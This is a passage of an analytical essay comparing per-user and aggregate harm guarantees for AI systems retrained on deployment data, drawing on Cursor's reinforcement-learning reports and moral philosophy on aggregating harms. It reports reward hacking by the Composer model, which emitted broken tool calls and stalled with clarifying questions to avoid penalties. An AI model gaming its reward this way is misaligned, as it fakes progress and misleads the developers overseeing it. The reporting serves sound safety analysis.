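# Per-user and aggregate harm guarantees for AI systems that learn from deployment

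## What the two kinds of guarantee promise

An AI system learns from deployment when its developer collects data or feedback from its users, updates the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and serves the updated model to those same users. Recommendation systems have long worked this way, and developers now apply the practice to chatbots and coding assistants. An aggregate guarantee bounds the total or average harm over all users or interactions, without specifying who bears it. A per-user guarantee bounds the risk or amount of harm for each user over a stated period. A per-interaction guarantee does the same for each exchange or decision. An update may lower average harm but leave a few users much worse off, so the same release can meet an aggregate guarantee and break a per-user one.

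### A model that changes every five hours

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has a model called Composer that reads and edits a programmer's files and runs commands on request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company retrains Composer on its users' reactions. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by making actions that earned a high reward more likely and actions that earned a low reward less likely.

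Each cycle starts with software in the editor that records what users do with the model's work. A data pipeline condenses billions of tokens (fragments of text) from these interactions into rewards, and the training system then adjusts all of the model's weights. Since the new version may be worse in some unexpected way, the team runs a suite of evaluations to look for significant regressions. If the results are good, the new version goes live. The cycle takes about five hours, so a user can encounter several versions of Composer in a day.

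*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains why training an earlier Cursor model required deploying new versions quickly. Tab suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. The formula for updating its weights is valid only for actions that the current version took, so after every update the trainers must put the new version in front of users to collect fresh data. Each round took 1.5 to 2 hours. In a simplified version of Tab's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and silence nothing. If a user would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which is positive exactly when p exceeds 25%. Training pushes the average reward upward. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted those it made at a 28% higher rate. The average reward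 is the same whether the rejected suggestions fall evenly on all users or mostly on people who write in an obscure programming language.

Cursor ran an A/B test of Composer 1.5, in which some users got the old version and others the new one. The new model's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%. These improvements are averages, so every programmer may have gained a little, or most may have gained more while some were worse off. The release test has the same limitation. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the main evaluation suite, CursorBench, consists of tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's engineers, and the accuracy score aggregates over all of them. A version that improved on common tasks but got worse on a rare kind could therefore pass.

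Composer twice learned to earn reward without doing better work, a failure known as reward hacking. The model calls tools to read files or run commands, and the pipeline at first discarded examples in which the call was invalid. Composer learned to emit broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never bring a negative reward. The team fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. In the second case, part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, and it could not be penalized for code it did not write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Its editing rate would have dropped steeply without a fix, but the team noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

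Jackson and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring. They argue that real users are less forgiving than a benchmark and that each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". That is partly right, but the users who file the report have already received the bad version. A falling editing rate is also easy to see because it shows up across the whole user base, whereas a hack that succeeded with only one user in a thousand would barely change the overall rate.

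### The guarantees in symbols

Let N people use a system over a stated period, say a year. Write π for the policy, the rule by which the system responds, which in a language model the weights determine. Let rᵢ(π) be the probability that user i suffers a harm of some stated kind during the period, and pᵢₜ(π) the probability that this user's interaction number t causes it. Then:

- Aggregate guarantee: (1/N) · Σᵢ rᵢ(π) ≤ α
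- Per-user guarantee: rᵢ(π) ≤ β for every user i
- Per-interaction guarantee: pᵢₜ(π) ≤ δ for every user i and every interaction t

For a limit on the amount of harm, expected amounts take the place of the probabilities.

A per-user limit of β implies an average of at most β, but an average limit barely limits any one user's risk. With a million users and an average limit of 1 in 10,000, a hundred people could face certain harm and the aggregate guarantee would still hold. A per-interaction limit of δ protects people less the more they use the system, because a user with n interactions may face a total risk of up to nδ. For example, a limit of one in a million per interaction allows a risk of up to 1% for someone who has 10,000 interactions in a year.

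A trained language model can also be safe on average but unsafe in individual exchanges. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studies methods that train a model to be helpful while keeping its average harmfulness score below zero. A separate model assigns the score C(x, y) to a response y to a prompt x, and a response counts as unsafe if its score is above zero. The paper calls a model "expected safe" if its average score is at most zero, and "critically safe" if this holds for every prompt and response. Suppose the responses to two prompts score −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model is expected safe even though half of its responses are unsafe. The paper calls this "safety compensation". It requires a scale with negative values, so that an exceptionally harmless answer can offset a harmful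 one. If harm is a count of injured people, no score is negative, and harmless cases can only bring the average closer to zero.

In their experiments, a small Llama model trained under the average limit reached an average score of −6.92, well within the safe range, but only 77% of its responses were safe. Their own method penalises max{C, 0}, so safe responses cannot offset unsafe ones, and it raised the share to 91%. When GPT-4 replaced the scoring model as the judge, the shares were 46% and 69%. The stricter objective helped considerably, but the trained model still fell well short of meeting it for every response.

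*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) deliberately limits the average, on the grounds that a limit on every sample would lead to "brittle max-violation optimization", in which the single worst response drives the training. Its penalty is the positive part of the average excess over the limit, whereas Peng and colleagues average the positive parts. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) leaves the model's weights unchanged and tracks a safety budget while the system generates a response, aiming to keep the total cost within the budget with probability one. This is a full per-interaction guarantee, but it applies to the cost function's score rather than the harm the score stands for.

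### Two policies for a million users

The two guarantees can differ greatly. In a hypothetical example, a million people use a system for a year, and it might do them one kind of serious harm.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Who is at risk | everyone, at 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 people, at 5%; the rest not at all |
| Expected number of victims | 100 | 50 |
| Average risk | 0.01% | 0.005% |
| Highest individual risk | 0.01% | 5% |

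Compared with policy A, policy B halves the average risk but makes the worst-placed user's risk 500 times larger. If the developer has promised at most 75 expected victims a year, only B is acceptable, but if it has promised that nobody will face a risk above 1%, only A is. The two promises rank the policies in opposite orders, and better data would not resolve the conflict because the example already specifies every probability.

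### Four choices that a guarantee has to make

Whoever writes a per-user guarantee has to choose the unit it protects, the period it covers, whether it limits risks or outcomes, and what counts as harm. People often conflate these choices, and any of them can change the verdict on A and B.

The unit matters because each person has many interactions with the system. Suppose each of the 1,000 exposed people under policy B has 1,000 exchanges in the year, all equally risky. A yearly risk of 5% then comes to about 1 in 19,500 per exchange, so B would pass a per-interaction limit of 1 in 10,000. The same problem is well known in differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one unit of data can affect a published result. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards agency NIST, covers the choice of unit.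 According to Captain Compliance's summary of the guidance, *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*, protection for a single event can be surprisingly weak for people with many data points, such as someone who buys a latte every day, and NIST recommends protecting the whole user as the safest default.

A guarantee also depends on the period it covers. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven forms of safety limit. Some apply at every step, while another, the joint chance constraint, caps the probability that anything unsafe happens during the whole period. The joint chance constraint is hard to train for directly, but *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a way around this. It gives each unsafe step a score of 1 − δ/(T + 1) and each safe step a score of −δ/(T + 1), where T + 1 is the number of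 steps in the period and δ is the risk allowed over all of them. The scores then sum to the number of unsafe steps minus δ. If the expected sum is at most zero, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ, so the probability of at least one is also at most δ. For a person with 1,000 exchanges a year and a yearly limit of 1%, the allowance averages 1 in 100,000 per exchange. Doubling the period at the same overall limit halves this allowance. The test can be stricter than the joint chance constraint because it counts every unsafe step. A policy whose rare failures each last ten steps uses up its allowance ten times as fast as one whose failures last a single step, even though the probability of any failure may be well within the limit.

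A guarantee can also apply ex ante, to each person's prospects before the outcome is known, or ex post, to what actually happens to each person. In the survey by Wachi and colleagues, this is the difference between a limit on expected total cost and a limit that the actual total must stay within with probability one. Policy A gives everyone the same low risk ex ante, but ex post it leaves about a hundred people seriously harmed, and their low risk beforehand does not remedy that. A guarantee that no user will suffer the harm would almost certainly fail under both policies. If the harms occur independently, the chance of a year without a victim is about e⁻¹⁰⁰ under A and e⁻⁵¹ under B. A workable per-user guarantee for any widely used system that still carries some risk therefore has to limit each user's risk.

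Either kind of guarantee can be absolute or comparative. An absolute limit depends only on how people fare under the new policy, while a comparative one depends on whether they fare worse than they would have under a stated alternative, such as the previous version or no AI system at all. If the 1,000 exposed people would have faced a risk of 8% without the system, policy B makes no one's prospects worse than having no system would, but it still breaches an absolute limit of 1%.

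*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) defines the comparative notion formally. Let Y(0) be a person's outcome under the old version and Y(1) their outcome under the new one, with 1 for good and 0 for bad. The harm rate is the probability that Y(0) = 1 and Y(1) = 0, or the share of people for whom the change turned a good outcome into a bad one. An A/B test measures the average of Y(1) − Y(0), which doesn't determine the harm rate. If half of users click under each version, the average effect is zero, but the harm rate could be anything from zero to one half, because no one sees the same person's outcome under both. Cursor's figure for lasting edits has the same limitation.

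### Why learning makes the conflict sharper

With a fixed system, a developer who has tested policy A can at least be sure that users get policy A. A system that learns from deployment moves away from what the developer tested. If it is trained on average reward, moving from A towards B raises its reward, because B halves the number of victims. Regret, the usual measure in learning theory, is also an aggregate, totalled over the whole learning period.

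A per-user guarantee is also harder to meet over a longer period, because the system keeps changing. If a new version is released every five hours, a user could encounter up to 1,752 versions in a year. A yearly guarantee has to cover all of them, while a test of the first version covers only the first five hours. If a yearly limit of 1% is split evenly, each version can have at most about a 1 in 175,000 chance of harming a given user. Each new version also needs its own release test, which could be wrong.

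It also matters whose feedback the system learns from. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's chatbot on "love" reactions, the hearts that users can attach to messages. Users put hearts on about 0.1% of messages, mostly in conversations about companionship with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and often to say goodbye. The team built a reward model that predicts hearts and combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version with the heaviest weight on hearts received 28% more of them, but its average helpfulness score fell by 16% and its safety score also fell.

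Everyone assigned to that version got the new behaviour, including the great majority who had never tapped a heart. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the model asked about half as many follow-up questions. Some users who typed something unclear got repeated farewells. Per 100,000 messages, the model received 28 more hearts and sent about 2,080 more messages containing "bye".

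The treatment of refusals is more worrying than the stray goodbyes, which are only a nuisance. Users seldom reward a refusal, even a proper one, so the heart model tended to give valid refusals lower scores. Filtering the training data helped only marginally, and the team relied on the separate safety reward to preserve valid refusals. The users for whom a refusal matters most are presumably few, and training on everyone else's hearts discouraged refusals. Han and colleagues report safety as an average score, which doesn't show whether the decline was small and spread evenly across users or concentrated among those few.

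## Moral arguments about one person's serious harm and many people's small benefits

The chatbot that Han and colleagues trained on users' heart reactions pleased some people more, but it may have become less safe for the few who needed a refusal. Moral philosophers have long debated whether many small gains can justify a serious harm to one person. Utilitarians judge a policy by total or average well-being, so enough small gains can outweigh any harm. Their opponents compare people's claims one at a time, and on the strictest version of that approach, the number of people who gain makes no difference.

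### Harsanyi's argument for the average

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up. Imagine an observer who must choose a policy for N people and will then become one of them, with an equal chance of being each. On imagining life as person i, the observer adopts that person's preferences. Harsanyi assumed that everyone, the observer included, maximises expected utility, which is the utility of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and then summed. If Uᵢ(π) is person i's expected utility under policy π, the observer's own expected utility is

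(1/N) · Σᵢ Uᵢ(π)

The observer compares policies by average utility. Under policy A from the previous section, the observer has the same 1 in 10,000 risk of harm as everyone else. Under policy B, the observer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being one of the exposed people and, if exposed, a 5% chance of harm, so the overall risk is 1 in 20,000. If the policies are otherwise alike, the observer picks B.

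Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, reached a similar result without the observer. If each person's preferences and society's ranking of policies both fit expected utility theory, and society's ranking respects any preference that everyone shares, then society's ranking must follow a weighted sum of individual utilities. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* presents the reasoning as little more than repeated use of the axioms of expected utility theory, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise fails.

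One candidate is the premise that society should maximise expected utility. The economist Peter Diamond pointed out in 1967 that this premise gives no reason to prefer a fair lottery. If it is equally good for Ann or Bob to get the only dose of a medicine, tossing a coin can be no better than giving the dose to Ann, though most people would think the coin toss fairer.

*Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer* (2010) treats the same problem as part of the observer's choice. The observer faces two kinds of lottery, one over who to be ("accidents of birth") and one over what then happens to that person ("life chances"). An observer who is indifferent between the two kinds has to ignore fairness, but one who distinguishes them can apply a curve φ to each person's prospects before averaging. This gives (1/N) · Σᵢ φ(Uᵢ), and a suitable curve penalises unequal prospects. Policy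 B's 5% risk is 500 times as large as policy A's 0.01% risk, but B imposes it on only one person in 1,000. The observer therefore switches to A if they count the 5% risk as more than 1,000 times as bad as the 0.01% risk.

The weights are also open to dispute. Mongin argues that a version of the theorem that does not depend on the observer's identity gives a generalised sum, which need not weight everyone equally. Without equal weights, the argument does not support a plain average.

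### Rawls, Taurek and Scanlon against adding up

John Rawls also asked what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, but in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) they have no basis for assuming an equal chance of being anyone. They also care little about gains above a secure minimum, and would find some of the alternatives intolerable. Rawls thought it reasonable under those conditions to follow maximin, which means choosing the arrangement whose worst position is best. Harsanyi replied that anyone who took maximin seriously could never cross a road. That is a good objection to using maximin for everyday risks, but Rawls intended it for a society's basic institutions. If we did apply it to A and B, the answer would depend on whether a position means a person's prospects or their outcome. A is better if it means prospects, since nobody's risk under A exceeds 0.01%. If it means outcomes, maximin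 ranks the two policies equally, because the worst-off person suffers the same harm whether there are 50 victims or 100.

In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) denied that numbers matter in themselves. In his example, six people will die without a drug. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, while the other five need a fifth each. Taurek would toss a coin to give everyone an even chance, even if the drug could save fifty others instead of five. If someone says that five deaths are worse than one, David can ask, "Worse for whom?" Each of the five would lose one life, as David would, and nobody would lose five. Similarly, many people's minor headaches do not add up to a migraine for anyone.

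Taurek also argues that if David owned the drug, he could keep it without wronging anyone, and infers that a third party who owned it, and had no special obligation to the five, could give it to David. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, attacks this inference using a choice between saving one stranger's life and another's arm. The person who would lose the arm may be permitted to save it instead of the stranger's life because they would bear the loss. A bystander would bear no loss, so they would not have that permission.

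The coin toss also leads to more deaths. Giving the drug to the five means one death, whereas tossing a coin means three on average, or 25.5 with fifty people on one side and one on the other. This is the basic objection to refusing to add harms across people. Taurek accepts the consequence, but few others have.

T. M. Scanlon gave the refusal a more systematic basis in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. A person can reject a principle only for personal reasons, such as the burden it would place on someone in that position, and may not combine those reasons with other people's. Rejecting a principle because it burdens oneself is unreasonable if every alternative would burden someone else much more.

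*Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram, 2006) quotes Scanlon's main example in full. Equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station. His hand is mashed and he is receiving extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The match has an hour left, and his injury will not get worse if the rescuers wait. Munoz Darde reports that most of us would interrupt the match even with a hundred million people watching. Together the viewers would lose about 2,850 years of viewing to spare Jones an hour of pain, but no single viewer would lose more than fifteen minutes. Bertram doubts that the example works as an appeal to common moral convictions, so the intuition is at least not universal.

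Parfit (2003) objects that the ban on pooling different people's benefits can fail people who are badly off. Suppose a health service can give twenty more years to one person who would otherwise die at 60, or ten more years each to a thousand people who would otherwise die at 20. The ban favours the 60-year-old, who would receive the largest individual benefit. A contractualist can reply that the young have stronger claims because they are worse off, but a bigger gain for the older person would bring the problem back. Parfit concludes that utilitarians go wrong by giving no priority to the worse off, and that contractualists could correct this mistake while still adding benefits together. Scanlon later remarked, according to Zhang's *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* (2024), "I was under no illusion that I had solved the problem of aggregation".

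### Adding only claims of comparable seriousness

Many people would save a large number of others from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death. They would also save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm. A pure utilitarian cannot accept the second judgment, and a strict contractualist has trouble with the first. Limited aggregation accommodates both judgments. Frances Kamm first outlined the position, according to *On the Moral Importance of Numbers*, and Alex Voorhoeve developed it in detail.

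Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, calls the principle Aggregate Relevant Claims. A claim counts only if it is serious enough compared with the strongest competing claim, and whoever is choosing satisfies the side whose relevant claims add up to more. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, proposes that a claim counts if one could sympathise with its holder for putting it ahead of the strongest competing claim. One can sympathise with someone who would rather keep the use of their legs than save a stranger's life, but not with someone who would let the stranger die to avoid a headache.

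These judgments are hard to combine consistently. Suppose a life has a strength of 1,000, a limb 100 and a finger 10, and a claim counts only if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest claim opposing it. Eleven limbs (1,100) then outweigh one life, and 111 fingers (1,110) outweigh eleven limbs. But a finger is too weak to count against a life, so the life outweighs the 111 fingers and the ranking is circular.

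Patrick Tomlin raises a related problem in *On Limited Aggregation*. With the same numbers, a rescuer should save 100 fingers (1,000) rather than five limbs (500). Adding one life to each side should change nothing, because the additions are equal. But fingers are too minor to count when a life is at stake, while limbs still count, so the side with the limbs now wins by 1,500 to 1,000.

Defenders can accept the circle but deny that it is a defect, on the grounds that the principle tells people what to choose from a given set of options and was never meant to rank outcomes from best to worst. This reply is coherent, but it makes the right choice depend on which other options are available. Defenders can also pair off claims before adding up the rest, so that the two lives cancel and the comparison is again between the fingers and the limbs. Van Gils defends a version of this called Sequential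 Claims-Matching. Pairing handles Tomlin's equal additions but does not remove the circle.

Liao and Lim (2024), in *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots*, propose a fixed threshold of seriousness that does not depend on which claims are competing. If the threshold falls between losing a finger and losing a limb, then limbs can outweigh a life but fingers can never outweigh a limb, and the circle disappears. The drawback is a sharp cutoff, since a million people with harms just below the threshold cannot outweigh one person with a harm just above it. Horton (2021), in *Partial aggregation in ethics*, finds that partly aggregative views all struggle with cases of this kind. The sharp cutoff may be easier to accept in a written safety commitment than in a complete moral theory, because a commitment has to name the harms it covers anyway.

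### Judging by prospects or by outcomes

The results of each choice so far have been certain, but a developer who releases an update imposes only risks. Fried (2015) points out in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that even someone who aims a gun at another person and fires is not certain to hurt them. Contractualists therefore need to decide whether a person's complaint depends on the risk beforehand or on the harm that occurs.

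Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante view, on which the strength of a person's complaint depends on their expected utility. Its main example is a million children who will die of a virus unless they get one of three vaccines. Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, independently of the others. Vaccine 3 saves 999,000 children unharmed but cannot work for the other 1,000, whose names the doctors already know. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, assigns values of 10 to full health, 8 to life with a paralysed leg and 0 to death.

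| | Average utility | Worst prospect of any child | Worst outcome expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Vaccine 2 | 9.99 | 9.99 | 0 |
| Vaccine 3 | 9.99 | 0 | 0 |

A utilitarian prefers vaccines 2 and 3 to vaccine 1 and has no preference between them, since about 1,000 children die either way. Frick ranks vaccine 2 first and vaccine 3 last. A guardian who cared only about one child would choose vaccine 2, and this is true for each of the million children. Whatever happens, doctors who use vaccine 2 can tell every child that they chose what was best for that child on the information they had. Doctors who use vaccine 3 could not say this to the 1,000 children for whom it was certain to fail.

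Ex post contractualists choose vaccine 1. Sophia Reibetanz, quoted in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025), argues that if we know a principle will harm someone, that person has a complaint based on the full harm, even if nobody can yet say who it will be. With a million children, it is practically certain that vaccine 2 will fail at least one, and that child's complaint is stronger than any complaint about a paralysed leg. Scanlon took this view in 1998 but gave it up in *Reply to Zofia Stemplowska* (2013), crediting an early version of Frick's article.

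The usual objection to the ex post view is that it forbids too much. It would make air travel wrong, because falling debris from aircraft will eventually injure someone on the ground, and that injury is worse than any one passenger's loss of a flight. Endörfer narrows the objection by applying the full complaint only to foreseeable harms. When a risk is spread evenly over n people, the harm is foreseeable if each person's risk is about 1/n or more. This permits remote risks to small groups, but it helps little with a product that has a million users, where any risk above about one in a million would count as a foreseeable serious harm.

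*Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, 2012) gives the best argument for looking at outcomes. In its example, two children will go blind unless a stranger gives them both the same one of two medicines. The first leaves each child with a considerable visual impairment, valued at 0.8 on a scale where full sight is 1. The second leaves one child fully sighted and the other with a severe impairment valued at 0.65, and each child has an equal chance of being the one with full sight. The second medicine therefore gives each child a higher expected value, 0.825 against 0.8.

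Suppose Teresa knew which child would do badly. If she gives priority to the worse off, she would refuse to impose the severe impairment on Bill to improve Adam's already better sight, and would also refuse if their roles were reversed. She therefore knows that with full information she would choose the first medicine, whichever child would do badly. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that it is irrational to choose otherwise merely because she doesn't yet know which child that is.

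They apply this to a 2009 decision by a US task force, which advised against routine mammograms for women aged 40 to 49 because the expected harms for each woman slightly exceeded the expected benefits. Women with undiagnosed cancers would do worst under that advice.

The argument depends on Teresa's priorities. A utilitarian with full information would choose the second medicine, because its total utility is 1.65 instead of 1.6, and would see no conflict. The argument also does not apply when only one person is at risk or when everyone will share the same fate, since a fully informed chooser would then sometimes take the gamble. It applies to a policy that is sure to create losers whom a fully informed chooser would always have protected.

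### Victims whose names nobody knows

On Frick's view, much depends on whether anyone can identify the victims in advance. In another of Frick's cases, a miner called Jones will die unless the company pays for a rescue. The same money could cut the risk of a fatal accident for 100 future miners from 3% to 1%, which would save two lives on average. Frick would rescue Jones, because Jones's claim to be saved from certain death is stronger than any one miner's claim to a two-percentage-point cut in risk. With 1,000 future miners, the same cut would save twenty lives on average, and Frick concedes that the view then "goes too far" and must be combined with a principle about total loss of life.

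Rüger replies that the ex post view needn't require abandoning Jones even in the smaller case. Two is only the expected number of deaths, and the chance of at least two is about 60%, so an ex post contractualist can take that uncertainty into account too.

Rüger's main criticism is that Frick's reasoning makes a vaccine's permissibility depend on what the doctors know. Suppose they have tested every child and know that a vaccine will fail exactly 1,000 of them, but a computer failure has destroyed the names. Every child has the same 99.9% chance of survival as with vaccine 2, so Frick's reasoning permits a vaccine that it would forbid if the names were recovered. Rüger finds this arbitrary, since the same 1,000 children would die under this vaccine whether or not the doctors had their names.

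In another case, a villain holds 26 people in glass boxes and offers a choice. He will either shoot at the one box made of ordinary glass and kill the person inside, or shoot at the other 25, where thicker glass will stop the bullets but the hostages will be left permanently disfigured, at 9.5 on the ten-point scale. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the weak box, any contractualist would save Zeta. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has an expected utility of 9.62 when the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 when he shoots at the others. So, as far as anyone knows, it is in each hostage's interest to let one of them die to spare the rest a relatively minor harm. If there were only 19 people in the thick boxes, each hostage's expected utility would be higher when the villain shot at those boxes instead. Frick calls this reasoning "counting the numbers without aggregating", while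 Rüger sees it as exactly the kind of adding up that contractualists set out to avoid.

*Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* shows that the principle of choosing whatever gives everyone better prospects depends on how people are identified. Zeta, identified by name, has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak box, but "the person in the weak box" is certain to be there. The paper prefers to count a policy as better for everyone only if it gives everyone better prospects under every way of identifying them. The opaque boxes then no longer justify the killing, because it gives "the person in the weak box" worse prospects. But this test would also remove much of what made the ex ante view permissive, since it would have to consider the prospects of "the child whom vaccine 2 will fail".

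### What the arguments imply for policies A and B

For an ex ante contractualist who knows which 1,000 users are exposed, policy A is clearly better. Each exposed person's risk is 4.99 percentage points higher under B than under A, while everyone else's risk is only 0.01 points higher under A than under B, so the strongest complaint against B is 499 times as strong as the strongest complaint against A. However, A results in 50 more victims than B in an average year.

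Public health has long faced the same choice between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, argues that ex ante contractualism captures many people's intuitions about this choice, though possibly not all of them. Given Frick's concession about the mine, even a defender of the ex ante view would presumably switch from A to B here if A harmed thousands more people.

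It also matters whether an ex ante contractualist may add complaints together. Ossenkopp (2026), in *Intertwined Fates and Why Ex-Ante Contractualism Cannot Handle Them*, criticises a version on which the right act minimises the sum of the relevant complaints, meaning those that are strong enough. The 1,000 exposed users' complaints against B add up to 49.9 expected harms. The other 999,000 users' complaints against A, each a hundredth of a percentage point of risk, add up to 99.9. On this version, B is right if complaints that small are relevant, and A is right if they are not.

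Now suppose nobody can tell who the exposed users are. On the available information, each user's risk under B is 1 in 20,000, half the risk under A. The ex ante contractualist now prefers B, although the same people will be exposed. This gives a developer a perverse reason not to find out who they are. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that if the information is easy to get, Teresa should get it, and that if she doesn't, she cannot justify her choice by her ignorance. Frick likewise excuses ignorance only when the burden of finding out exceeds justifiable limits. A developer with detailed usage records can often find out with moderate effort, and so cannot easily claim this excuse.

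For an ex post contractualist, someone ends up with the same serious complaint under either policy. Scanlon's view allows the number of people harmed to decide between equally strong complaints, so it favors B, with 50 expected victims to A's 100, whether or not anyone knows who is exposed. If the harms are independent, B produces fewer victims than A in more than 99.99% of cases, so a fully informed chooser would almost always choose B too. But the same contractualist might reject both policies if a third option would harm nobody and only be somewhat less convenient for each user.

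### Consent, compensation and the option to leave

Informed consent would remove much of the conflict if people could give it. Someone who knowingly accepts a 1 in 10,000 risk in exchange for a useful product has little to complain about beforehand. Under B, the 1,000 exposed people need to know that their own risk is 5%. If the developer tells them only that the average risk is 1 in 20,000, they have agreed to a much smaller risk than the one they face. Learning from deployment adds a further difficulty, because agreeing to one version of a system does not mean agreeing to later updates.

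The option to leave has value for the same reason and under the same condition. According to Endörfer, Scanlon thinks a person's choice to face a risk typically affects what others owe them only to the extent that the choice could have changed the likelihood of harm. The option to leave changes very little for users who don't know they are in danger. If the developer warns the exposed users and all of them can leave without much loss, the expected number of victims under B falls from 50 to zero. If half of them depend on the system for their work and stay, it falls only to 25, and those who stay have a worse alternative to accepting the risk.

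Compensation raises a different problem, which Endörfer illustrates with Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path and loses an arm to falling debris. Ten million people are in his position, each with a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of this injury. Most people would say that Jeb should be compensated for the arm. But if his complaint is only against the risk, then on the ex ante view he seems to be owed only a millionth of that compensation. Suppose that $1 million would be fair for a lost arm. Paying $1 to every person under the flight path costs $10 million, the same as paying $1 million to each of the ten expected victims. The first scheme compensates everyone for the risk beforehand, so Jeb receives only $1, even after he loses his arm. Endörfer calls this the callousness objection.

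An ex post contractualist can justify the second scheme directly, because the complaint belongs to whoever suffers the injury. Compensation also makes the ex post view less restrictive, since a victim who receives enough has a weaker reason to reject the activity. But compensation works poorly for death and for injuries that money cannot repair. Someone must also establish that the system caused the harm, which is difficult when, as Kallus showed, nobody observes the same person's outcome under both versions.

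### The guarantee that follows from each set of premises

If a harm is equally bad for everyone, an aggregate guarantee follows from Harsanyi's premises and giving everyone equal weight. Minimising average risk is then the same as maximising average utility, leaving aside the system's benefits, and the distribution of risk does not matter in itself.

A per-user cap needs the premise that each person must be able to accept the policy from their own point of view beforehand. Let H be the size of the harm and bᵢ the benefit that user i gets from the system over the period, measured in the same units. The system is worth the risk to that user only if

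rᵢ ≤ bᵢ / H

For a person whose benefit is worth a thousandth of the harm, the cap is 0.1%, so policy A passes and policy B fails for the exposed users. The cap differs from person to person, and a single cap for everyone has to be low enough for those who benefit least. When interests conflict, the cap is also more demanding than Frick's standard, which requires the smallest possible maximum complaint. That complaint could still be large if every available policy puts someone at serious risk.

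A strict ex post view limits outcomes instead of risks, so no one may be seriously harmed for the sake of smaller benefits to others. No widely used system with any remaining risk can be guaranteed to meet this limit, so in practice an ex post contractualist has to settle for compensating victims and reducing their number.

Under a floor plus an average, the developer first rules out every policy that puts any user above a fixed risk β of serious harm, then chooses the remaining policy with the lowest average risk. Limited aggregation partly justifies this rule, because it stops small conveniences from outweighing serious harms. But it is not enough to justify the floor in the choice between A and B, where every victim suffers the same harm and all the claims are relevant to one another. Justifying the floor there also requires the ex ante premise and the judgment that very small differences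 in risk do not count against large ones.

With β at 1%, the rule selects A over B, but it would select over both a third policy that exposed the same 1,000 people to a 1% risk and everyone else to none. Only ten people would then be harmed in an average year. The same 1,000 people would still bear all of the risk, so someone who objected to B because of the inequality itself, rather than the size of the risk, would also object to this policy.

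## Experiments on which distributions people choose

Harsanyi expected people who did not know their own place in society to choose the distribution with the highest average, while Rawls expected them to choose the one whose worst position was best. When researchers put the choice to groups of paid volunteers, most groups chose the highest average that kept everyone above a guaranteed minimum. This resembles the combination of a floor and an average in the previous section.

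### Income rules chosen before anyone knows their income

*Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey, 1987) tested whether groups could agree unanimously on a rule for sharing income, and whether they would choose Rawls's rule. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) describes the longer series of experiments that followed, at universities in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw.

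Each group consisted of five students, who read about four rules: maximise the lowest income, maximise the average, maximise the average above a floor, or maximise the average while limiting the gap between richest and poorest. Anyone choosing a floor or a limit also had to name the amount. In the basic version, the students first practised alone, drawing a slip from a bag after each choice to learn their income class and their pay, at $1 for every $10,000 of income. Three of the rules select these distributions in one practice problem:

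| Income class | Highest average | Highest average with a floor of $14,000 | Highest floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | $32,000 | $31,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium high | $27,000 | $24,000 | $20,000 |
| Medium | $24,000 | $21,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium low | $13,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Low | $12,000 | $14,000 | $15,000 |

Raising the lowest income from $14,000 to $15,000 costs the middle class $2,000 and the top class $10,000. Rawls's rule requires these losses, but a floor of $14,000 does not.

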